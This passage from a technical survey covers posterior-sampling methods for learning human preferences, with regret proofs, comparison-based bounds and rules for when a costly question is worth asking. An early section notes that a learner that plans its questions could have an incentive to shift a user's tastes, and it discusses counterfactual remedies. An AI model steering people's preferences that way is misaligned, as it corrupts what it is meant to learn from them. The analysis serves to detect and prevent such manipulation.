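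Suppose that each time a user sees a style, its reward rises by 0.5 through familiarity. The user starts with rewards of 1, 0 and 2 for styles A, B and C, and so prefers C. The learner asks about A and B twice, which is reasonable under its prior. The rewards are now 2, 1 and 2, and the chance that the user prefers A to C has risen from 0.27 to 0.5. If the learner had asked about A and C twice instead, that chance would have stayed at 0.27. The learner's questions have therefore partly decided which style it will find to be best.

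Posterior sampling has no incentive to change a user's tastes, because it draws a fixed reward function and never plans for how its questions might affect them. It can still change them by accident, and it tends to show people what it already predicts they like. A learner that plans a whole sequence of questions, with a model that allows tastes to change, would have an incentive to change them.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest a counterfactual remedy. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone will put in an envelope in an hour's time can write its own, but it gains nothing by tampering if its target is what the envelope would have contained had nobody turned the agent on. In elicitation, the corresponding target is what the user would have preferred without being asked the questions. This is difficult to observe for one person, but it can be estimated for a group by asking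 some users the final question without the earlier ones. Randomising the order of questions also helps, since it shows whether the order matters.

Ghafouri and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty. They cite sixty years of behavioural research showing that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues in the context, especially on questions of value. In such cases there may be no earlier preference for a counterfactual to recover. (People who are still discovering their own tastes are a separate problem, which belongs with errors in the model of the person.)

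The table lists the assumptions, with the one about the environment split into its two parts.

| Assumption | Role | Typical violation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two draws are independent given the history | Varied questions and simpler proofs; the posterior doesn't need it | The learner reuses one draw and compares an option with itself | Draw again, or redraw until the options differ |
| Preferences and environment are independent in the prior | Convenience: allows two separate posteriors | A common cause, such as habits formed around a reliable colleague | Keep a joint prior, or ask directly |
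| Answers depend only on preferences | Correctness | People judge unfinished trajectories by what they expect to happen next | Model their beliefs, or compare trajectories with the same ending |
| Answers are independent given the reward function and the question | Correctness, especially of the learner's confidence | Duplicates, memory, rankings split into pairs, shared biases | Remove duplicates; model rankings and individual people |
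| Behaviour depends on rewards only through the policy | Correctness, but only when learning from demonstrations | Habits, spoken remarks | Add memory to the state; treat remarks as extra evidence |
| Options have independent priors | Convenience, often wasteful | Similar options have similar rewards | Use a Gaussian process or another joint prior |
| Asking doesn't change preferences | Correctness, and what "correct" means | Familiarity, leading questions, preferences made up on the spot | Randomise the order; compare with people who haven't seen the earlier questions |

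## What has been proved about it?

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives a short proof for ordinary rewards that limits how much value the learner can lose before it has learned what the person wants, if the assumptions in the previous section hold. Thompson sampling can lose a lot in one round only if the round is also expected to provide a lot of information, and the total information to be gained is limited. Novoseller and colleagues later extended the argument to comparisons of trajectories.

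### Paying for information with regret

Suppose first that the learner makes one draw per round and sees a numerical reward between 0 and 1. Let $p_i$ be the probability that option $i$ is best. The learner's uncertainty about the best option $a^*$ is the *entropy*

$$H(a^*)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

This is zero when the learner is sure and at most $\ln 3\approx1.10$ with three options. In the running example it starts at 1.03. The information gain $I_t$ is the amount by which the learner expects round $t$ to reduce this entropy. The *information ratio* is the squared expected regret in a round divided by the information gained in that round:

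$$\Gamma_t=\frac{\bigl(\mathbb E_t[r(a^*)-r(a_t)]\bigr)^2}{I_t}$$

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes the information ratio as roughly the regret incurred per bit of information about the optimum. The ratio is the square of the expected regret divided by the information gained. Suppose the user always gives a thumbs-up to their favourite style, half the time to their second choice, and never to their third. In the first round, Thompson sampling has an expected regret of 0.465 and gains 0.458 units of information, so the ratio is 0.465² / 0.458, or about 0.47.

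Now suppose that the ratio never exceeds some number $\bar\Gamma$. The proof has three steps:

1. By definition, the expected regret in round $t$ is $\sqrt{\Gamma_t I_t}$, which is at most $\sqrt{\bar\Gamma I_t}$.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of $T$ square roots is at most the square root of $T$ times the sum of the terms inside them. The total regret is therefore at most $\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,T\sum_t I_t}$, with the information gains averaged over possible histories.
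3. The gains add up to the total expected fall in entropy. Entropy starts at $H(a^*)$ and can't go below zero, so the gains add up to at most $H(a^*)$.

Together these give

$$\mathbb E[R_T]\le\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,H(a^*)\,T}$$

The average loss per round therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$. With three options, $\bar\Gamma$ is at most 1.5, as explained below, so the bound for 100 rounds is 12.4. A learner that always drew from its prior without updating it would lose 46.5. The actual loss would be much smaller than 12.4, because a few thumbs-up or thumbs-down answers are enough to identify the reward function. If the prior had given style A a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, the bound would have been 4.1. Russo and Van Roy believed theirs were the first regret bounds for any algorithm to tighten as the learner becomes surer which option is best.

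### What keeps the ratio small

The regret is squared because small differences are hard to detect. The divergence between two distributions measures how well observations from one can rule out the other. By *Pinsker's inequality*, if two distributions of a reward between 0 and 1 have averages that differ by $\delta$, the divergence between them is at least $2\delta^2$. A gap in reward therefore guarantees an amount of information proportional to the square of the gap.

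Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is best, which lets Russo and Van Roy rewrite the expected regret as

$$\sum_a p_a\bigl(\mathbb E[r(a)\mid a^*=a]-\mathbb E[r(a)]\bigr)$$

Each term measures how much the learner would raise its forecast for an option if it found out that the option was best. If finding this out would change the forecast, then trying the option gives evidence about whether it is best. So when regret is large, the learner must also gain information about which option is best.

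With $K$ options, the square of this sum is at most $K$ times the sum of the squared terms, again by Cauchy–Schwarz. The sum of the squared terms is at most half the information gain, by Pinsker's inequality. The ratio is therefore at most $K/2$, which for three options is the 1.5 used above. If rewards are linear in $d$ known features, a similar argument with matrices gives $d/2$. For a thousand report designs described by five features, this lowers the bound from 500 to 2.5.

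These bounds leave little room for improvement. For any number of options $K$ and rounds $T$, there is a prior under which every algorithm loses at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$. However, the entropy can be a poor measure of difficulty when many options are nearly the same. If a report can have any length, finding the exact best length could take unlimited information, although a rough answer would do. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) instead measures the information needed to learn a rough version of the unknown parameters, which is much less information.

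### From rewards to comparisons

In Dueling Posterior Sampling, the learner draws two models of the environment and the person, follows the best policy for each, and asks the person which trajectory they prefer. Novoseller and colleagues prove that the learner eventually settles on the best policy, then bound the regret it accumulates while learning.

The consistency proof relies on the learner trying every action in every reachable state infinitely often, which is enough for it to learn the environment's dynamics. If it stopped trying one of these actions, its belief about that action's reward would stay uncertain, so some later draw would eventually give the action a reward high enough to make it part of the best plan, and the learner would try it again. For the rewards, the proof uses a region around the current estimate that contains the true values with probability $1-\delta$, together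 with an argument that this region shrinks to a point.

That last claim is slightly too strong, because comparisons of equally long trajectories can't reveal a constant added to every reward. This constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

*A fixed opponent.* Here only the second policy comes from posterior sampling, and the first, the opponent, comes from a distribution that never changes. The answer $y$ is again $\tfrac12$ if the person prefers the second trajectory and $-\tfrac12$ otherwise. The proof assumes a *linear link*: the probability of preferring a trajectory rises in proportion to its lead in total reward. With the rewards scaled suitably, the expected answer is the second trajectory's total reward minus the first's. Replacing the second policy with the optimal one would therefore raise the expected answer by exactly the second policy's regret, because the opponent's reward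 is the same either way and cancels.

An answer therefore works like a noisy reward for the second policy, and the information ratio becomes

$$\Gamma_i=\frac{\bigl(\mathbb E_i[y_i^*-y_i]\bigr)^2}{I_i}$$

where $y_i^*$ is the answer that the person would have given if the second policy had been optimal, and $I_i$ is the information that round $i$ gives about the optimal policy. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, rewards are linear in $SA$ visit counts, so the ratio is at most $SA/2$ once the learner knows the dynamics. A deterministic policy picks one of $A$ actions for each state and each of $h$ steps. There are $A^{Sh}$ such policies, so the entropy is at most $Sh\log A$. After $N$ comparisons, in which the second policy has taken $T=Nh$ steps, the regret of this policy grows no faster than

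$$\sqrt{\frac{SA}{2}\cdot Sh\log A\cdot N}=S\sqrt{\frac{AT\log A}{2}}$$

*A converging opponent.* In the real algorithm the opponent comes from the other posterior draw, so its distribution changes as the learner learns. Consistency ensures that this distribution converges, and Novoseller and colleagues use this to show that the limit on the ratio is still $SA/2$. The same argument applies to the first policy. Doubling the one-sided rate gives their main theorem, that the total Bayesian regret grows asymptotically no faster than

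$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $T$ the number of steps the learner has taken, and $\log$ the natural logarithm.

The theorem shows that regret per step falls towards zero, but it gives little information about a learner that can ask only a few questions. With rewards scaled as in the proof, the regret from one comparison is at most 1. For a problem with 10 states, 5 actions and episodes of 10 steps, the theorem's bound stays above this trivial limit until the learner has made about 32,000 comparisons, even if the asymptotic rate applied from the start.

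### The conditions

The theorem needs three main conditions:

- The person's utility for a trajectory is the sum of separate rewards for its steps.
- The link between utility and preference is linear.
- The learner works out the dynamics in the limit, so the guarantee is only asymptotic.

The first condition rules out people who judge a trajectory by its worst moment or its ending. The third matters less if the learner knows the dynamics in advance, because the bound for one policy against a fixed opponent then holds for any number of rounds.

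The linear link is the most restrictive condition, since it excludes the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the best style is worth 2 and the learner's second option is worth 1, so its regret is always 1. Under Bradley–Terry, replacing it with the best style would raise the probability of winning by 0.23 against an opponent worth 2, by 0.15 against one worth 0, and by only 0.004 against one worth $-4$. Because the opponent's worth no longer cancels out, the change in the probability of winning no longer measures regret.

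Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits*, show what might replace the linear link. In their setting, the learner chooses one option and sees a yes or no, with a probability that is a logistic function of $\beta$ times the reward. Almost all earlier bounds grew exponentially with $\beta$. This made little sense, because a larger $\beta$ makes good options easier to tell from bad ones. They prove that the information ratio is at most

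$$\frac{9d}{2\alpha^2}$$

whatever the value of $\beta$. The number $\alpha$ is the reward of the best option under the least favourable reward function.

This doesn't carry over directly to comparisons. Against a fixed opponent, the "reward" in the formula becomes the second option's lead over that opponent. If the opponent is the best option under some possible reward function, no option has a positive lead under that function, so $\alpha=0$ and the bound is infinite. In Dueling Posterior Sampling, the opponent converges to the best policy, so this case would arise in the proof.

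The information-ratio argument also requires the learner to choose each policy with exactly the probability that it is best. The widened Gaussian in the proof by Novoseller and colleagues isn't the exact posterior, so these probabilities can only match approximately. But their algorithm performed well in simulations with logistic answers, so the conditions may be stricter than the algorithm needs.

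### Why the usual linear-bandit proofs fail

Existing proofs for linear bandits bound the regret by adding up the learner's uncertainty about the options it has chosen. Each choice reduces the uncertainty about that option and similar ones, so the sum can't grow quickly. Since this model is also linear, it might seem simpler to reuse one of those proofs.

With comparisons, the learner incurs regret on both trajectories but learns only from the difference between them. Suppose that both reports begin with the same long preamble, which the user dislikes. The preamble counts twice towards the regret, but the user's answer gives no information about it because the preamble cancels from the difference. A standard proof would limit the uncertainty about the differences between the reports that the learner has shown, but this does not directly establish how good either report is.

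Novoseller and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the regret of one policy with what the learner finds out about the best policy. The preamble can still cause regret for a while. But as long as the learner is unsure about the preamble, some pairs of draws will produce one report with it and one without, and the answer will be informative.

### Later guarantees for cumulative regret

Later work removed some of these conditions, usually by changing the algorithm. In *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, Wu and Sun (2023) study problems in which rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. Their algorithm adds random noise to its estimates, which has a similar effect to sampling from a posterior. They prove that its worst-case regret grows as $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that it runs in polynomial time. The algorithm skips comparisons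 it predicts will be uninformative, and the theorem describes the trade-off between regret and the number of questions. For nonlinear models, they propose a version closer to Thompson sampling, with a Bayesian guarantee.

Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, study single decisions in changing contexts, with rewards linear in $d$ features. They add a "feel-good" term that shifts the posterior towards reward functions under which the best option has a high reward, so the learner explores more optimistically than the evidence alone would justify. They prove that the algorithm's regret over $T$ rounds is of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible rate. The proof relies on choosing the two options in each comparison independently given the history, which removes a term that involves both.

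*Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (Mao, Fan and colleagues) proves a $\sqrt T$ guarantee for a much broader class of models, including nonlinear ones. The result shows that trajectory comparisons can be enough for efficient learning. It does not show that posterior sampling achieves the same rate, because the algorithm is a form of Q-learning.

### A guarantee for the final recommendation

All of these theorems concern cumulative regret. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* gives the first Bayesian guarantee on simple regret for trajectory comparisons. Its algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), is inspired by top-two Thompson sampling but, like Dueling Posterior Sampling, doesn't redraw when both draws lead to the same policy.

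PSPL builds its priors from $N$ stored comparisons and a model of the rater who made them. In this model, the rater answers according to a personal estimate of the true reward function $\theta$. The estimate is drawn from a Gaussian around $\theta$ with variance $1/\lambda^2$ in each direction, so a larger $\lambda$ usually puts it closer to $\theta$. The parameter $\beta$ measures how consistently the rater follows this estimate. The stored trajectories can also be evidence about $\theta$, because a competent person's behaviour reflects what is valuable.

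For a fixed $N$, after $K$ new comparisons of episodes with $H$ steps, the simple regret is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2AH^3}{K}}$$

up to logarithms, with high probability. Halving the regret therefore takes about four times as many comparisons.

According to the theorem, the bound also falls exponentially as $N$ grows, which is harder to accept. With a reasonably reliable rater, the formula gives almost zero regret after a thousand stored comparisons, however many states there are. That can't be right in general, because a large problem may have many reachable states that the stored trajectories never visit.

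The term for rater error is also odd, because it can be larger for a well-informed rater than for a poorly informed one. It depends on a limit $B$ on the size of a trajectory's features and on the smallest reward gap $\Delta$ in the stored pairs. With $N=1000$, $\beta=10$, $B=1$, $\Delta=0.1$ and four features, the bound on the error rate is 0.16 for a well-informed rater ($\lambda=50$) but only 0.001 for a poorly informed one ($\lambda=1$). Under the lemma, an answer is an error when it contradicts the rater's own estimate, so a rater who consistently follows a wrong opinion makes few errors by this definition.

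In the paper's simulations, regret fell as raters became better informed and as the number of stored comparisons grew. Good stored data therefore probably help, but the theorem doesn't reliably predict how much.

### Average users and worst cases

A Bayesian guarantee limits the regret averaged over the prior, while a worst-case guarantee holds for every reward function in the model. A Bayesian guarantee can therefore hold even when people with unusual tastes have high regret. In the running example, the Bayesian bound for 100 rounds was 12.4. Users who prefer style C make up a fifth of the prior, so the average would stay within the bound even if each of them had a regret of 62 and everyone else had none.

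In their earlier paper on posterior sampling, Russo and Van Roy use Markov's inequality to generalize this point. For example, if users are distributed according to the prior, at most one in ten can lose more than ten times the bound. They also show that if the prior is wrong, the bound grows by at most a factor equal to the largest ratio of a reward function's true frequency to its prior probability. If the true frequencies are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the prior probabilities are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, this factor is $0.2/0.05=4$. There is no guarantee if the prior gives the user's reward function a probability of zero.

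If the options and the prior are completely symmetric, for example with a uniform prior over all directions of a reward vector, the regret is the same for every reward function, so a bound on the average regret also bounds the worst case. Priors based on earlier users are rarely symmetric, because they are meant to favour common tastes.

### The benchmark from numerical rewards

Posterior sampling is better understood when the learner sees a numerical reward at every step. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proves that the plain algorithm, with one draw per episode, has Bayesian regret of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ after $K$ episodes, plus a smaller term that matters mainly at the start. When the dynamics and rewards may differ from step to step, no algorithm can guarantee a better rate across all priors. The result holds for any joint prior,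 including those in which beliefs about rewards and dynamics are correlated, and it doesn't require the learner to become consistent first.

With rewards rescaled so that each step is worth between 0 and 1, the rate that Novoseller and colleagues proved for Dueling Posterior Sampling is about $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$ for $K$ comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is larger than the new bound by a factor of $\sqrt S$ and has the same form as the first bound for posterior sampling with numerical rewards, from 2013.

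| Result | Feedback | Rate, ignoring constants and logarithms | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russo and Van Roy | Numerical rewards, single decisions, $d$ features | $\sqrt{d\,H(a^*)\,T}$ | Bayesian, any number of rounds |
| Novoseller and colleagues | Trajectory comparisons, linear link | $S\sqrt{AT}$ | Bayesian, asymptotic |
| Wu and Sun | Trajectory comparisons, linear features | $\sqrt T$, times a polynomial in the problem's size | Worst-case |
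| Li, Zhao and Gu | Comparisons of single options, linear features | $d\sqrt T$ | Worst-case |
| *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* | Trajectory comparisons and stored data | $\sqrt{S^2AH^3/K}$ | Bayesian, simple regret |
| Goo and Hong | Numerical rewards at every step | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | Bayesian, any prior |

Part of the gap may come from the method of proof. Goo and Hong show that bounding the information ratio and the entropy separately can combine the worst cases of two different priors, which makes the resulting bound much too large. Novoseller and colleagues bound the two separately and use the largest possible entropy, whatever the prior.

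But the new proof doesn't transfer easily to comparisons. It starts from the fact that, given the history, the sampled model and the true model have the same distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. The expected regret is then the expected difference between what the learner's policy would earn in the sampled model and what it earns in the true one. This difference splits into errors about rewards and errors about transitions, and both shrink as the learner visits each state and action more often. A learner that asks for comparisons still sees every transition, so the argument about transition errors could carry over. But it never sees the reward of an individual step, so more visits needn't reduce its errors about rewards. It may not even be able to match the rate for numerical rewards, since each pair of episodes gives one noisy bit about rewards instead of $2H$ separate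 readings.

Boone, Kone and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* that nobody has proved a worst-case bound for plain posterior sampling in multi-step problems, even with numerical rewards. They modify the algorithm so that the posterior draw determines only when to explore. If the best policy under the draw also looks best according to the data so far, the learner follows it. Otherwise, the learner follows a fixed exploration policy for one episode. For any given problem with a single best policy, the regret then grows only as $\log K$. A similar rule might suit preference elicitation, because a policy that looks best under one draw isn't necessarily the most useful one to ask about. However, the proof relies on seeing rewards directly.

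## When should the learner ask if asking has a cost?

In a dueling bandit, the learner acts and asks at the same time, because the two options it compares are the actions it takes. Many assistants have to choose between acting and asking. Suppose an assistant delivers one report each morning and gets no feedback. It can ask the user a question, but then it writes no report that day.

### The bandit alignment problem

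Jeon and Van Roy study this choice in what they call a *bandit alignment problem*. In each round, the learner either takes an environment action or asks a query. It then observes an outcome and earns a reward that depends on its choice, the outcome and the person's preferences. It tries to maximize its long-run average reward but never observes the reward.

Their test version is the problem from the section on independence assumptions, where arm $a$ produces outcome 1 with probability $\phi_a$ and $\theta_a$ describes the person's preference. Each arm has its own query, which the person answers "1" with probability $\theta_a$. The reward for an action with outcome $o$ is

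$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{for any query}\\ o\,\theta_a+(1-o)(1-\theta_a) & \text{for pulling arm } a\end{cases}$$

An arm is good if it tends to produce the outcome the person likes, so the learner has to find out both what the arm does and what the person wants.

With 16 arms, an arm chosen at random is worth 0.5 on average, and the best arm about 0.80. Choosing at random therefore loses 0.30 per round, while asking loses 1.80, or six times as much. Asking is still worthwhile if the answer improves enough later rounds. But a good learner has to ask less and less often, because asking at a constant rate makes its loss grow in proportion to time. If it asks once every hundred rounds, for example, it loses at least $T/100$ over $T$ rounds. The loss also grows this way under any rule that keeps trying every action with some fixed minimum probability.

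### Why Thompson sampling never asks

Thompson sampling takes each action with the probability that it is the best one. A query always earns $-1$ and no arm has an expected reward below 0, so any arm beats any query in every draw from the posterior. The probability that a query is best is therefore zero, so the learner never asks.

Without answers, the learner's beliefs about each $\theta_a$ stay symmetric around 0.5, so every arm keeps an expected reward of 0.5, however precisely the learner comes to know what the arms do. With 16 arms, it loses 0.30 per round indefinitely, or about 3,000 over 10,000 rounds. Jeon and Van Roy prove that regret grows linearly with time.

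(Their lemma also has the learner picking arms uniformly at random in every round, which is exact only at the start. Suppose that there are three arms and the learner discovers that one of them produces each outcome half the time. That arm is worth exactly 0.5, so it is best only if the other two are both worth less, which has a probability of one quarter instead of one third. This doesn't affect the theorem, because all three arms still have the same expected reward.)

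Even without a penalty, a question that took up a turn would earn 0 and would still never be the best action. If a question earned 0.3, the learner would ask whenever every arm's sampled value was below 0.3, regardless of how much it would learn from the answer. Upper-confidence-bound methods, which choose the action with the highest plausible reward, fail in the same way.

In the running example, Thompson sampling does worse than not exploring. An ordinary bandit learner gains information by varying its choices, but the assistant gains none if the user never reacts to reports. It therefore keeps choosing styles A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and loses 0.93 per report on average, compared with 0.8 if it wrote A every day.

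This weakness was known by 2014, when *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) listed kinds of information that Thompson sampling doesn't properly take into account. One is *indirect* information, which comes from actions that teach the learner about other actions but aren't worth taking for themselves, with a costly question as the extreme case.

### Exploring first and exploiting afterwards

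The learner could instead ask all its questions at the beginning. Jeon and Van Roy describe the usual way of aligning language models like this, since developers gather preferences before deploying the model. In their version, the learner spends $\tau$ rounds taking whichever action would provide the most information, which is always the one it has tried least. It then pulls the arm with the highest expected reward.

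They prove that the regret of such a learner is at least of order $|\mathcal A|+T$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, counting arms and queries. The first term arises because the learner explores hopeless arms as thoroughly as promising ones. The second arises because an exploration phase of any length has some chance of ending with the wrong arm ranked first, and the learner then pulls that arm forever.

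Their simulations with 16 arms used $\tau=3{,}200$ and $\tau=16{,}000$, or 100 and 500 tries of each of the 32 actions. The learner still failed to identify the best arm in a significant number of runs. Half of the exploration consisted of questions, so by the figures above, 3,200 rounds of exploration lose about 3,400 on average. A learner that never asked would be ahead until at least round 11,000.

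The theorem holds $\tau$ fixed while $T$ grows, so it counts against exploring for a fixed time and then stopping for good, but it doesn't rule out a separate exploration phase. A designer who knows the number of rounds in advance can choose $\tau$ to match. After $\tau$ rounds the errors in the estimates are of order $1/\sqrt\tau$, so for a given number of arms, the total loss is at most of order $\tau+T/\sqrt\tau$. If $\tau$ is proportional to $T^{2/3}$, the loss grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$.

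### Information-directed sampling

*Information-directed sampling* chooses the action, or random mixture of actions, that minimises the information ratio (squared expected regret divided by information gained). The proofs in the previous section used this ratio to analyse Thompson sampling, but here the learner computes it in every round to decide what to do. An action with high expected regret can be worth taking if it is informative enough. Russo and Van Roy show that the learner never needs to mix more than two actions.

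The running example shows how this leads to questions. Writing style A has an expected regret of 0.8 and provides no information. A question earns $-1$ when the best style would have earned 2, so its regret is 3. Suppose the learner asks with probability $q$ and writes A otherwise, and that a question provides an amount $g$ of information. The ratio is

$$\frac{\bigl(0.8+2.2\,q\bigr)^2}{q\,g}$$

It is infinite at $q=0$, so the learner must ask sometimes. Setting the derivative to zero gives $q=0.8/2.2\approx0.36$. More generally, if acting has regret $\Delta_{\text{act}}$ and no information, and asking has regret $\Delta_{\text{ask}}$, then

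$$q=\frac{\Delta_{\text{act}}}{\Delta_{\text{ask}}-\Delta_{\text{act}}}$$

or 1 if this is larger than 1. The amount of information $g$ drops out. It only determines which question the learner asks, and at first that is the comparison of A with C. If the user prefers A, the expected regret of writing A falls to 0.37 and the probability of asking falls to 0.14. After the same answer again, it is 0.05. The learner asks less often as it has less to gain, and nobody has to set a schedule.

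However, the formula doesn't account for how many reports are left. If this is the last report of the year, asking is pointless, but the learner still asks with probability 0.36. Russo and Van Roy designed the method for long horizons, where the best action hardly depends on how many rounds remain.

The most informative question is not always the most useful one. Comparing A with C provides 0.30 bits and comparing A with B only 0.25. But if the learner could ask just one question, the comparison with B would raise the expected value of each later report by 0.34, and the comparison with C by only 0.25. Asking loses 2.2 in value (the question's cost plus the report not written), which the question about B recovers after seven reports and the question about C after nine. However, a learner that judged every question by its immediate effect on the next decision would assign no value to a question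 that can change the decision only in combination with later answers. Boutilier found this weakness in looking one question ahead. Russo and Van Roy report that a method of this kind, the *knowledge gradient*, can pick an inferior action in every round forever.

For the bandit alignment problem, Jeon and Van Roy prove that information-directed sampling has regret of at most

$$\sqrt{33\ln(4T)}\;|\mathcal A|^{3/4}\,T^{3/4}$$

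This bound grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per round tends to zero. But it is numerically very loose. With 16 arms and 16 queries, it stays above 2 per round, the most any learner could lose, for about a billion rounds.

In the simulation, the method did much better than that. Averaged over 10 random instances with 16 arms, its regret grew roughly as $\sqrt T$, while the regret of both explore-first learners grew in proportion to $T$. Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that the true rate is $\sqrt{|\mathcal A|T}$, the same as for an ordinary bandit problem of this type. Ten instances of one artificial problem are weak evidence for a general rate, but they are enough to distinguish $\sqrt T$ growth from $T$ growth. The experiment didn't include an explore-first learner with $\tau$ matched to the horizon or any modified form of Thompson sampling, which would have been harder to beat.

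### Posterior sampling with a separate rule for asking

The proof of the $T^{3/4}$ bound itself uses a modified form of Thompson sampling. Since information-directed sampling has the smallest possible information ratio in every round, Jeon and Van Roy only need to find some other method whose ratio they can bound. Theirs works as follows:

1. Draw a set of outcome probabilities and preferences from the posterior, and find the best arm under that draw.
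2. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, pull that arm.
3. With probability $\varepsilon$, ask the person about that arm instead.

The learner samples only among the arms, so the low reward of a query no longer prevents it from asking. When there are more rounds than actions, it asks in each round with probability $\varepsilon=\sqrt{|\mathcal A|/T}$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $T$ is the number of rounds. With 32 actions and 100,000 rounds, it asks in about one round in 56, or roughly 1,800 times. Those questions lose about 3,200 in total reward, whereas never asking would lose about 30,000. Because $\varepsilon$ is smaller for longer horizons, the earlier objection to asking at a constant rate doesn't apply.

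Jeon and Van Roy use this method only as a step in the proof. But their theorem linking regret to the information ratio applies to every algorithm, and their bounds on this method's ratio hold whatever has happened so far. The method therefore appears to have the same $T^{3/4}$ guarantee as information-directed sampling. Setting $\varepsilon=(|\mathcal A|/T)^{1/3}$ in their formula improves the growth of both guarantees to $T^{2/3}$.

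The negative result applies to a learner that puts queries and arms in one list and chooses from it according to each item's probability of being best. It doesn't apply to a learner that uses posterior draws to decide what to ask about and another rule to decide when to ask, or to dueling bandits, where every query consists of options that might be best. The result also depends on the learner never seeing its reward. If the user rated each report, ordinary Thompson sampling could learn without asking.

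Roijers, Zintgraf and Nowé had already separated the two decisions in 2017, in an algorithm called *Interactive Thompson Sampling*. They worked on *multi-objective* bandits, in which each arm produces several scores, such as the speed and the fuel cost of an ambulance plan. The learner sees the scores but doesn't know how much weight the user gives each one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) objects to fixing the weights in advance, because engineers would then have to guess at a trade-off that other people should decide.

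In every round, Interactive Thompson Sampling pulls an arm and makes two draws from the posterior, each containing average scores for every arm and a set of weights for the user. If the best arm differs between the two draws, it also asks the user for a comparison. This happens less often as the posterior narrows.

Its successor drops the assumption that the user's utility is a weighted sum of the scores. Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*, use a Gaussian process, which can represent any smooth utility function. In each round the learner

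1. draws one set of average scores for the arms, and removes every arm that another arm equals or beats on all objectives;
2. draws two utility functions, and finds the best remaining arm under each;
3. asks the user to compare the two arms' sampled scores, but only if the arms differ, if a statistical test finds a significant difference between their past results, and if enough rounds have passed since the last question;
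4. pulls the first arm.

They draw the scores once instead of twice because a user can't settle a disagreement about what the arms do. In their test, this reduced the number of questions without affecting regret.

In one example, an arm has average scores of (0.4, 0.4) and two others have (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1). The user values balance enough to prefer the first arm. Under any weighted average, though, at least one of the lopsided arms scores 0.5 or more, while the balanced arm scores 0.4. The 2017 algorithm can't represent this preference, and its regret kept growing. The new algorithm did almost as well as Thompson sampling with the true utility function. On 30 random problems with 20 arms and two objectives, it had 5.8% more regret than that benchmark after 1,500 pulls.

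Making the learner wait between questions reduced the number of questions but moderately increased regret. With a wait of 5, 10 or 20 pulls, the learner asked 79%, 64% and 45% as many questions as it did with no wait. After 500 pulls, its regret was 19%, 25% and 39% higher than the benchmark's. Roijers and colleagues suggest that the questions improve when the learner has had more time to study the arms.

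These results don't quite answer Jeon and Van Roy, because here asking a question doesn't reduce the reward or take up a turn. The disagreement rule also ignores the cost of a question. In the running example, two draws initially disagree 62% of the time, so the learner would ask with probability 0.62 whether a question cost 0.1 or 10. Information-directed sampling would ask with probability 0.62 at a cost of 0.1, 0.36 at a cost of 1, and 0.07 at a cost of 10. Using the disagreement rule with expensive questions requires accounting for the cost manually, for example through the waiting period.

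In *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024) let the learner plan when to ask. It has separate budgets for pulls and questions, and only its final recommendation counts. They first compared three fixed schedules on 10,000 random problems, all with a form of top-two Thompson sampling. The learner identified the best arm 72.7% of the time when it asked every question before the first pull, 67.8% when it asked them after the last pull, and 75.1% when it spread them evenly. A learner that knew the user's utility function identified the best arm 83.3% of the time.

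Asking late did badly because the learner had already spread its pulls over arms that the user would never have wanted. Early questions compared made-up scores, since the learner knew nothing about the arms yet, but it still learned from the answers which arms to concentrate on.

Their planner does better than any of these schedules. Before each step, it draws a bandit and a user from the posterior, simulates steps until both budgets run out, and records whether the simulation ends in a confident recommendation. After 100,000 simulations, it either asks a question or pulls a particular arm, whichever had the best average result. On 30 problems, it found the best arm 78.4% of the time, against 74.5% for evenly spaced questions and 85.3% for the learner that knew the utility function. Better timing closed about a third of the gap between those two. Posterior sampling still determines the content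 of each question. The learner draws one utility function and one set of scores, then asks about the top two arms under that draw. The planner's computation becomes impractical with many arms or objectives.

### Choosing whom to ask

If several people can answer, the learner must also decide which of them is worth paying. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, study this in the *hidden-utility bandit*, on which Jeon and Van Roy based their problem. Each arm produces items at random, and the learner sees the items but not their values. In each round it either pulls an arm or pays a teacher to compare two items. Teachers differ in price and in *rationality*, a parameter $\beta$ that multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, so teachers with a higher $\beta$ make fewer mistakes.

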